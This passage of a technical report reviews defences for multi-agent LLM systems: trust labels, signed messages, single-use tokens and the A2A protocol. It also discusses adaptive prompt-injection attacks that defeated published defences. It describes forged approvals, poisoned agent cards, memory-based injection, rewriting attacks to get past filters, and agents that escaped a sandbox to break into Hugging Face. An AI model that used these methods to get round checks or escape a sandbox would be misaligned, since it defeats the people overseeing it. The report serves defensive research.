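If trust labels can only fall, an agent eventually can't do much, a problem called label creep. SPA gives a good measure of this because Girrens and Wang ran the same system with and without its label checks.

SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan using only six kinds of step. Code then follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any action would receive data it shouldn't. The planner gets no second attempt, so nobody can use the checker's rejections to adjust a bad plan until it passes.

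SPA also carries labels from one request to the next. In one example, a user has the agent fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice's contents, its label and a short description separately. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, and when the plan retrieves the contents, the original label comes with them. A past flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app shows what can happen when labels don't carry over. Text from an untrusted document or website could enter the app's memory of the user's preferences, and the app would then send every later conversation to the attacker.

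Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's tasks, first as single requests and then as series of related requests, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano:

| Set-up | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Series of requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Series of requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

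The label checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. On single requests, the checks rejected the plan and ended the run about 53% of the time, usually because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required more trust. The checks stopped four of the 949 attacks, and writing the whole plan before reading anything had already stopped the rest.

The benchmark may understate the value of the labels, because its attacks mostly plant instructions, which a fixed plan resists without labels. It is a weak test of false values like Message B's account number, against which the labels matter most, and Girrens and Wang say that it also barely tests attacks that wait in memory. All four successes came from the banking tasks. Memory worked fairly well. When an earlier request had saved what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the label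 checks on and 95.4% with them off.

The arrangement of the agents also affects how far labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without using any language models. They divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among the agents, with some calls needing the results of others. Certain calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that received labelled content kept the label, even if it was only passing the content on. Their measure of the damage is

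$$\text{utility loss} = \frac{\text{tool calls that introduce the label or run under it}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

They describe the label as marking sensitive data, but an untrusted label would spread in the same way.

With five agents that used tools and four sensitive calls per task, a star network, in which every message passes through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network for the task. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more and a ring about 3. A mesh matched the ideal because content went directly to the agent that needed it. If one orchestrator handled both supplier payments and travel bookings, a supplier's email passing through it would restrict the bookings too.

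Across nine arrangements, denser connections went with smaller losses (rank correlation −0.96). Adding agents also reduced the loss, but in a mesh the number of channels to watch grows with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every arrangement, which is another reason to give the payment tool only to the payer. Even the ideal network had losses, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. Their measure counts calls that a policy might block, not tasks that failed, so it is better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many tasks would fail in a real company.

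Kolluri and colleagues try to recover some of the lost usefulness by giving the planner the policies. FIDES doesn't do this, so its planner may open a variable without accounting for the actions this will rule out. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. Its tool descriptions state each tool's policy, and it tracks its own label. Before opening a variable, it must give a reason and list the actions it intends to take next. It can also request an endorsement from the user.

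They also dispute how earlier studies counted the cost. Those studies reported losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo by comparing a protected agent that never asks for approval with an unprotected one that in effect had unlimited approval. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues argue that many real products already ask a person before consequential actions, so a fairer measure is how often each design has to ask. These are their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

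| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, while FIDES needed 36.8. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. On a second benchmark, in which agents used imitations of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals, whereas 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded against the basic agent. These results are close to a best case for Prudentia, because the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted.

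Labels reduce the work for a company that would otherwise have a person approve every payment, but they cause some tasks to fail for a company that wants no approvals at all. The AgentDojo results also depend on the assumption that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. That seems optimistic, because Anthropic's paid testers seldom refused a clearly dangerous command. People might pay more attention to each request if there were fewer of them, but the study didn't test that.

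### Trust that agents earn

Fixed tiers don't account for an agent's history. Reports from the agent that reads supplier emails stay untrusted even after a year of accurate work. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that bases trust on behaviour by scoring each message and keeping a record for each agent.

The scoring works in three steps:

1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the message together with the task and the earlier messages.
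2. Simple classifiers examine the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of the text. They estimate the probability that the message fails each of six standards: factual accuracy, logic, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language. He and colleagues call the result A-Trust.
3. The system blocks the message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold.

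The system also removes an agent if it has flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries.

In the main tests, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and flagged about 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. The removal rule found every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. One attack intercepted messages to make the team refuse its task. The attack's success rate on physics questions, with all four agents connected to each other, fell from 94.6% to 23.5% when the system blocked messages, and to 1.4% when it also removed agents.

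The removal rule caught the attackers in these tests, so they must have misbehaved in most of their messages. A more patient attacker could have an agent behave well until a large payment comes up. He et al. argue that in this case the message scores would block the bad messages and the record would expose the agent, but they didn't test this.

Their own figures suggest that the record would help very little. Suppose the system flags 85% of malicious messages and 8% of harmless ones, and a share $q$ of an agent's messages are malicious. The expected share of flagged messages is

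$$0.85q + 0.08(1-q)$$

This exceeds 80% only when $q$ is above about 93%. An agent that sent one malicious message in 20 would have about 12% of its messages flagged, barely more than an honest agent. Only the message score could stop that malicious message from reaching the payer, and it would miss about 15% of such messages. A lower threshold for removal would catch attackers who send malicious messages somewhat less often, but no threshold on past behaviour can catch an agent whose first malicious message does the damage.

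Message B would also be hard to score because it is clear, relevant and well written, and its only fault is that it's false. A-Trust does worst on the standard of factual accuracy, where a single threshold wrongly flagged 33% of messages that had no factual fault. In doubtful cases, the system has another model check the facts with Google Search, which is unlikely to turn up a supplier's bank account.

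The reader's record describes only the reader's own behavior, but the false claim comes from someone else. An honest reader with a perfect record will still pass on Message B accurately. A malicious email may also compromise the reader before its record shows any fault. So although a bad record is a good reason to take permissions away from an agent, a good record is a poor reason to raise the trust label on what the agent has read.

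## What do signed messages prove, and what do they leave open?

A permission or a trust label protects the payment office only if the software can verify which agent sent a message. Otherwise, someone who can write to the shared memory under the orchestrator's name can act with the orchestrator's permissions and trust tier. Signatures prevent this impersonation, but they don't help when the real orchestrator sends a bad order.

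### How a signature works

To sign a message, code combines the text with a secret key in a mathematical function and attaches the result. The receiver's code then uses a key to check the result against the text. The check fails if anyone has changed the text, even one digit of an account number, or signed it with the wrong key.

In a public-key scheme, the analyst signs with a private key and everyone else checks with a public one, so the payer can verify the analyst's messages but can't forge them. A cheaper method, HMAC, uses one shared secret $k$ to create a tag $t$ for a message $m$:

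$$t = \text{HMAC}(k, m)$$

The receiver checks a tag by recalculating it and comparing the two, so any agent that can check a tag can also create one. If all four agents in the payment office shared a secret, an attacker who stole it from the reader could sign as the orchestrator.

A signature stays with the message, whereas an encrypted connection protects the message only on the way from one computer to the next, like the checksums between M.I.T.'s gateways. But agents rarely forward a message unchanged. When the analyst agent reads the reader agent's report and writes a new one, the analyst's signature covers only the new text.

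A provenance record can restore some of the history. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tag each signed message with the agent that wrote it, the task that produced it and the chain of earlier contributors. If the record also listed outside sources, the payer's software could detect that a supplier's email had contributed to an account number and label the number untrusted. Code outside the model has to write this record, because a compromised agent could leave the email out.

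### A token for one payment

A valid signature doesn't show that a message is new. If a dishonest supplier got hold of last month's genuine payment order and sent it again, the signature would still be valid and the company might pay twice.

A task-bound, single-use token prevents this. It is a signed permission that works for one task and only once:

1. After an approval, an issuer writes a token that names the task, the permitted action and its limits, adds a nonce (a number that it never uses again), and signs the whole thing.
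2. The agent presents the token when it calls the tool.
3. Code in front of the tool checks the signature and compares the task and the limits with the call.
4. The code looks up the nonce in a list of used ones. It refuses the call if the nonce is there, and otherwise records it and allows the call.

The limits need to be narrow. A token for "one supplier payment" would also authorize a payment to the thief's account, so the payment office's token should include the account number and the amount.

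| What goes wrong | Signature alone | Single-use token naming the account and amount |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes an order under the orchestrator's name | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone changes the account number after the approval | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone resends an old, genuine order | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| A compromised reader reports a false account number | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the issuer checks the number |
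| An honest reader passes on Message B | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the issuer checks the number |

The compromised reader doesn't need to steal a key if the software signs whatever the reader writes, because the false report then gets a valid signature.

### What A2A and OWASP ask for

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for how agents request work from each other, including across companies. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Production systems that follow it must encrypt their connections and authenticate every request. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that they must also check whether the caller may perform each operation, though each company decides what to allow.

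A2A's rules on signatures cover the agent card, a file that gives an agent's address, skills and login requirements, but signing the card is optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing a card and checking one are separate settings that developers have to turn on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A2A messages have no standard signature field, so a company that wants signed messages has to add its own.

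*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks through agent cards. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker's server. Checking the signature exposes the change. In the other, the card's descriptions contain injected instructions, which the client agent reads. A signature doesn't stop this if the card's publisher wrote the instructions. Ghumare says a company should verify the signature, then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

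A2A also lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorization. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too and pass the request up, until it reaches a person. In the payment office, the payer could ask the orchestrator, which could ask the finance manager. The protocol doesn't define what the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and it has no standard token tied to a task. It does include a warning that agents shouldn't assume one approval covers later messages on the same task.

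An A2A message also has no field for the operation the sender wants. The receiver must infer the operation from the text, so a policy check between two agents has no operation name to look up. AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity tools for agents, proposes that the sender declare the operation. The receiver would treat the declaration as untrusted and use it only to narrow what the sender could already request. Otherwise, a compromised agent could give itself new powers by declaring them.

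AGNTCY also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to support its case for task-bound authority. Those agents had a legitimate objective but found an illegitimate way to pursue it. The example is only partly convincing, because the agents escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw, and a token restrains an agent only where its actions pass through code that checks the token.

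OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, asks for more protection of the messages themselves. Its non-binding list of the ten main risks for AI agents, published in December (OWASP, 2025), includes insecure inter-agent communication as entry ASI07. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the risk as unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing or injection.

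Security vendors list similar defences. Aikido lists connections in which both sides prove their identity, signed messages, protection against replayed messages, and authenticated ways of finding other agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* adds registries with signed agent cards. Aikido also warns about messages whose content has not been "semantically validated", but none of the four defences it lists checks content.

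### From 31% to 2.8%

Paul and Nandy report that signing with provenance, on its own, cut the success of injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. That is a very large effect for a defence that doesn't inspect what a message says. Their test used four attacks, with 50 versions of each:

| Attack | Success before signing | Could signing with provenance stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised agent puts instructions in its output | 36% | No, if the agent's own software signs the output |
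| An agent sends replies so long that they crowd out the receiver's rules | 28% | No, for the same reason |
| An agent's output imitates a system message | 34% | Yes, if the receiver insists on the system's own signature |
| An agent requests work from agents outside the planned route | 26% | Yes, if code compares the provenance record with the route |

Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents all of these attacks except the long replies, because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. That's true, but the first attack doesn't require forgery. They define it as a message produced by a compromised agent, which can sign its own bad output.

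The 2.8% average also looks odd. If signing had completely stopped the other three attacks and left the long replies at 28%, the average would be 7%. An average of 2.8% means signing must also have stopped most of the long replies, which the paper's explanation doesn't cover.

One possible explanation is that the test inserted the attack messages directly into the channel without valid signatures. The receivers would then have quarantined nearly all of them, whatever they contained. In that case, the 2.8% is good evidence that the defense works against forged messages, but no evidence about compromised agents. Paul and Nandy don't describe how the messages entered the channel. Their stated attacker controls only what an agent reads, which would suggest that the messages came from real agents and had valid signatures. The provenance records may also have made the receivers more cautious, but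 the paper doesn't test the records separately from the signatures.

The results for other attacks are easier to interpret. With signing, injections in tool results still succeeded 43% of the time, and injections in user input still succeeded 19% of the time. Message A arrives in a tool result, so signing wouldn't protect the reader from it. The success rate of attacks that manipulate the orchestrator's coordination fell from 28% to 18%.

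### A reviewer that approves everything

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests a much stronger attacker, who already holds the signing key. The pipeline has four agents: a Supervisor that routes each task, a Researcher that retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator that approves or rejects the task, and an Executor that carries it out. The Researcher and the Validator run on Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and the Supervisor is ordinary code.

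The Executor's tools work on a database of headers from 1,000 Enron emails, so the team could see whether an attack changed anything. They wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds.

When authorization is on, the Executor acts only if it has both a single-use, HMAC-signed token tied to the task and permission from a policy check. The policy check decides separately from the Validator and never reads the retrieved documents.

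The team measured the damage as the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out:

$$\text{Unsafe Action Rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks carried out}}{\text{all unsafe tasks}}$$

They also introduced a measure of whether the attack had defeated the reviewer, even if it did no damage:

$$\text{Judgment Bypass Rate} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe tasks where the attack skipped or defeated the review}}{\text{all attacked unsafe tasks}}$$

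In the first attack, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval for every task and signed a matching token:

| Authorization | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| On | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% bypass rate follows from the set-up, since the replacement never reviews anything. But the measure is still useful, because a company that counted only bad payments would see zero in the second row and might never learn that an attacker controlled its reviewer.

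### The key and the policy

Safin and colleagues then switched the two parts of the authorization on separately, against the same attacker:

| Authorization | Unsafe Action Rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

They ran this comparison with only one seed, but the token result hardly needs more. Anyone who holds the key can create a valid token, so checking the token can't stop them. Tokens are meant to stop attackers who don't have the key, and the team hasn't yet tested one, so the experiment doesn't show that tokens are useless.

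The 0% for the policy check needs more caution. In the main tests, the policy copied the label the team had given each task, so it refused exactly the tasks they had marked unsafe. The team also wrote a second policy that didn't use the labels but listed which resources each kind of action may touch, and it too gave an Unsafe Action Rate of 0%. But the same team wrote the tasks and both policies, and the second policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, so either policy was bound to produce 0% as long as the Executor always consulted it. The experiment is good evidence that a policy check can still stop unsafe actions when the reviewer fails, but it doesn't show how often a company would write the right policy.

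With a perfect policy, the system didn't need its reviewer, the Validator. It blocked every unsafe task and completed every safe one even though the Validator approved everything. A real company needs a reviewer mainly to check actions that its policy allows but that might still be wrong. For example, if the payment office's policy didn't check account numbers against the supplier list, it would allow a payment based on Message B, and a compromised reviewer would approve it.

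It also matters who issues the tokens. In this pipeline, compromising the Validator gave the attacker both the approval and the token. Under AGNTCY's proposed design, a separate service would issue the token after a person approved the specific action, so a compromised agent couldn't create its own. The agent could still ask the person to approve something harmful.

Tokens can also leak in transit. Ghumare points out that when agents pass a credential down a chain in their messages, every agent in the chain can read it. A2A therefore recommends delivering the credential directly to the agent that requested it. If that isn't possible, the issuer should at least make sure only that agent can use it.

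### A forged approval that backfired

In the second attack, the Validator was honest, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated statement that the task had already passed review, with high confidence and from a proper source. The Validator received the Researcher's summary without being told where it came from.

This attack produced no unsafe actions, even with authorization off. The Validator treated the claim as suspicious and rejected every unsafe task. But it also rejected 59.3% of the safe tasks with authorization off and 49.1% with it on. The difference is probably due to chance, because the token and the policy check can only stop tasks that the Validator has approved.

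The attack therefore caused no harmful actions but may have blocked a lot of ordinary work. It's hard to say how much, because Safin and colleagues don't report how many safe tasks the Validator rejects when the documents are clean. Blocking ordinary work might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to delay the company's payments.

To recover the lost work, the team added an Observer, a boundary screen between the Researcher and the Validator. It makes one extra call to the same model, which looks for claims that someone has already approved the task or that further review is unnecessary. It deletes those claims and passes on the rest. It can't approve or block anything. These are the results with authorization on:

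| | Without the Observer | With the Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Judgment Bypass Rate | 0% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe Action Rate | 0% | 0% |

The Observer made the system far more useful but the Validator slightly less safe. The 4.2% corresponds to about three of the 72 reviews of unsafe tasks, so the exact figure means little. The team's plausible explanation is that the forged approval had made the Validator treat every task as suspect, and that once the Observer removed the approval, the Validator had to judge the tasks on their merits and sometimes got them wrong. The policy check stopped the unsafe tasks that the Validator approved.

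A screen that cleans a message can thus hide evidence of an attack from the next agent. The Observer could leave a marker where it deleted something, as ResumeShield does, but the marker might make the Validator suspicious of everything again. It may be better to report the deletion to a person or record it in a log, and show the Validator only the cleaned text.

The Observer removed the forged claim in 97.2% of the attacked runs. In a separate test on 60 clean and 60 attacked cases, it made no mistakes. Safin and colleagues attribute this to how blatant the forged approval was, and caution against expecting the same result when an attacker adapts. They also tested only one model and one pipeline, and another model might be more likely to act on a forged approval.

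## How much do these defences stop, and does it last when attackers adapt?

Researchers in this field usually test defences with attacks whose writers didn't know the defence, so Safin and colleagues' caution about attackers who adapt applies to most of the field's success rates.

### Four defences, apart and together

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* gives unusually detailed figures for a combination of defences. Its test system has six agents, made up of an orchestrator, four specialists (retrieval, code, analysis and compliance) and an agent that produces the output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack routes, and counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. Every agent already had a prompt telling it to refuse unauthorised requests.

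They then added four defences. Besides signing with provenance, these were a sanitiser at each agent's boundary, limits on each agent's tools, and a detector that looks for unusual patterns in who writes to whom. The sanitiser checks a message's format and length and uses a small classifier to look for instructions. These are the attack success rates by the route of the attack:

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
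|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The combination did better on every route than any single defence. Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average over the 14 routes, but averaging the table's last row gives 3.2%, not 4.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

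The sanitiser's result on messages between agents is stranger, because the attack success rate stayed at exactly 31%. The sanitiser is designed to inspect every one of those messages, and its length limit is meant to stop one of the four attacks in that column. Perhaps it didn't run on those messages in the test, or perhaps it never detected an instruction that came from another agent. The paper doesn't show which, but the second explanation would count against boundary screens.

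The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by now, and the table of attacks gives the highest rate among the three for each route. The baseline is therefore a worst case across models and may not describe any one system. The attack texts also favour the defences, because the team revised texts that failed in the early rounds to get past the agents' prompts, but didn't revise any to get past the four defences. The 4.2% rate therefore comes from attacks that hadn't adapted to those defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. MAS-Guard's similar fall, from 27.1% to 4.8%, came from tests with ready-made benchmark attacks.

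*Beyond Single-Model Injection* has the footer of the main proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but its slides list it under an ICML workshop called AIWILD. Workshops generally review papers less strictly than the main conference.

### Fifty attempts at 4.2%

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

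$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-s)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 35% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Fifty attempts isn't many when each one takes a single email. The payment office in the earlier example receives ten malicious emails a month, so it would receive fifty in five months, and a thief needs only one to result in a payment.

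Real attempts aren't independent, though. The 4.2% is an average over hundreds of different texts, and it's possible that most of them never work and a few work nearly every time. Resending a text that never works gains nothing, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks. These inputs succeeded again 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against other models. The formula is a rough guide for an attacker who sends varied texts without learning from the results, and it probably underestimates the success of one who does learn.

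### Learning from each refusal

A static test uses the same attack texts, fixed in advance, against every defence. An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that "adaptive" covers two abilities. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the agent and its defence work. An iterative-adaptive attacker sees the results of earlier attempts and revises the next one.

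*AttriGuard* (2026) tests its defence against a program that writes attacks using a description of the defence and a summary of what it visibly did, such as which tool calls it blocked. The program can run the whole agent up to 200 times for each test case.

Adaptive tests usually count a case as a success if any attempt worked, so some of the increase over a static score comes from repetition rather than adaptation. Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by giving a language model up to 15 attempts to make another model break its rules, with and without access to its earlier attempts and the replies. The attacking model succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see that history, and in none when it had just as many attempts but no history.

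Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests across 21 scenarios:

| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the models. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so stopping there was also arbitrary. The models had no separate screen. They also had no tools, so a successful attack could produce a bad answer but not a harmful action.

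The results also depend on the attacker. For each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also made about three times as many attempts. An attacking model can also refuse to write some attacks that a person might be willing to write.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that static scores don't last. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team picked the type of attack that seemed most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly tries some texts, scores the results and uses the scores to produce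 better texts.

Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The 12 include some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, but these are the results for several that target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | Above 95% |
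| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

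The first two had let through as few as 1% of static attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues think this happens because developers build a defence around known attacks and then test it on attacks of the same kind. That can work for a while with a spam filter, since most spam resembles earlier spam. But an attacker targeting a particular defence will look for whatever its developers left out.

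The attacks still got through when the team combined several filters. This fits Alotaibi and Ahmed's finding that the failures of their seven layers overlapped.

Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Against the filters, the automated attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a company can keep private. But the team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people produced 123 successful injections against the filters, even in the strictest setting. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people collectively succeeded every time, though a typical attacker doesn't have 500 people helping.

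The rates also don't necessarily apply to every defence or every current model. All 12 defences depend on a model reacting differently to hostile text, and the study didn't test integrity labels or policy checks that ignore the text. Newer models probably take more effort to break, since first attempts rarely worked in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Still, a near-zero score on a static test was almost useless for predicting how these defences would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

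### A firewall that scores zero

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Indirect Prompt Injections* whether a simple screen is enough to protect an agent or whether the benchmarks are too easy. Their screen is a language model that reads each tool result alongside the user's request and removes suspicious instructions before passing the result on. Paul and Nandy based their sanitiser on this work.

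On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the screen cut attack success from 57.7% to 0%. It also lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 83.0% to 74.1%. CaMeL also has a 0% attack success rate, but it completes only 53.6% of harmless tasks, so on these numbers a company would have little reason to use CaMeL's separate planner and labelled data.

The perfect score led Bhagwatkar and colleagues to examine the benchmarks, where they found faults that can push results in either direction. Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Agent Security Bench, which also supplied some of MAS-Guard's results, adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose them, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the team removed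 that feature, attack success against an agent with no defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original success rate therefore came from the benchmark's design, and a defence can look very effective by reducing that inflated rate.

The team then attacked the screen in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They began with existing attacks, went on to a set of more deceptive templates, and finally had a language model rewrite the attacks over ten rounds, using knowledge of the defence and feedback from it. They ran this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks and compared their screen with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injected text and delete it:

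| Defence | Existing attacks | With deceptive templates added | With adaptive rewriting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their screen | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor had published a rate of 0.47% across AgentDojo. Nearly all of its drop in performance here came from the template attacks, before any attack was adapted. So static tests fall short partly because their attacks are old and crude, and stronger fixed attacks would expose some weak defences with little effort. The team's own screen held up better, but more than half of the successful attacks on it needed the adaptive stage. The 30% would probably have been higher with more than ten rounds of rewriting.

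### Adaptive tests on teams of agents

Few adaptive tests cover systems with several agents. An, Li and colleagues (*ACIArena*, 2026) studied attacks that start with one malicious agent and spread to the others. When they optimised the attacks against defended systems, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 36.7% on AutoGen, from 3.3% to 13.3% on AgentVerse and from 0% to 10% on MetaGPT, three frameworks for building teams of agents. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 cases, which would make each one quite imprecise, but the rate rose on all three frameworks.

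Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested teams of agents that discuss medical cases. Their defence checks the diagnoses and recommendations in a patient's record against the symptoms and test results. They also tested the two kinds of adaptive attacker separately:

| Attacker | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence | 19–52% | 3–14% |
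| Rewrites the text after seeing the system's answer | 54–84% | 27–35% |

The defence helped against both, but the attacker gained far more from feedback than from knowing the design. The agents all read the same record, so these attacks didn't have to survive being passed from one agent to another.

Other multi-agent defences use a model to check whether an action is aligned with the task. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2026) criticises these checks because their definitions of "aligned" are brittle and the checker has only part of the context. Its replacement generates a graph of the permitted sequences of agents and blocks any run that deviates from it.

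Two defences that restrict what can pass have done better under adaptive attack. *AgentSys* (2026) has worker agents deal with untrusted content and lets them return only output that fits a fixed template. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini, static attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time without the defence and 0.78% with it. The rate with the defence rose to 1.43% when the developers wrote an attack for it by hand, and to 2.06% when a program refined the attacks.

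*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) independently tests Progent, a defence that works outside the agent's model. Against Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and a handmade adaptive attack 2.6%. The lower figure is more likely due to a weak adaptive attack than to adaptation making attacks less effective. Under attack, agents completed 20.8% of Slack tasks with Progent and 47.5% without it. Runs with Progent also made about 15 times as many calls to a model.

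These results fit the idea that limiting what a message can do is a longer-lasting defence than trying to recognise bad messages. They don't establish it, because one handmade attack is a much weaker test than those Nasr and colleagues ran.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate Claude Code's auto mode, and reports the results in its announcement of the new default. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as by leaking sensitive data or enabling financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time, though OpenAI changed that mode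 soon afterwards.

This is a very good result, and Anthropic could not tune auto mode to the scenarios because they were kept secret. But it is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the same models resisted nearly every attack without any safeguards. Their average attack success rate was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. If Anthropic calculated the rate that way, auto mode had only about two successful attacks to prevent.

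Another limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, rather than adapting them to these models. In the replay test by Jain and colleagues, attacks worked much less often on a new target than on the original one, so an attacker who optimised attacks against Opus 5 itself might do better.

Even as a static test, the evaluation leaves some uncertainty about the attack success rate. Its 720 failed attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario are closer to one observation than to ten. Counting each scenario once, the evaluation rules out a success rate above about 4% on similar scenarios, with 95% confidence. If all 720 attempts were independent, that limit would be about 0.4%.

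In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the strengthened version caught about half of those the original had missed. Apollo's attacks begin with the agent already doing something harmful, so the 7% and the zero measure different things.

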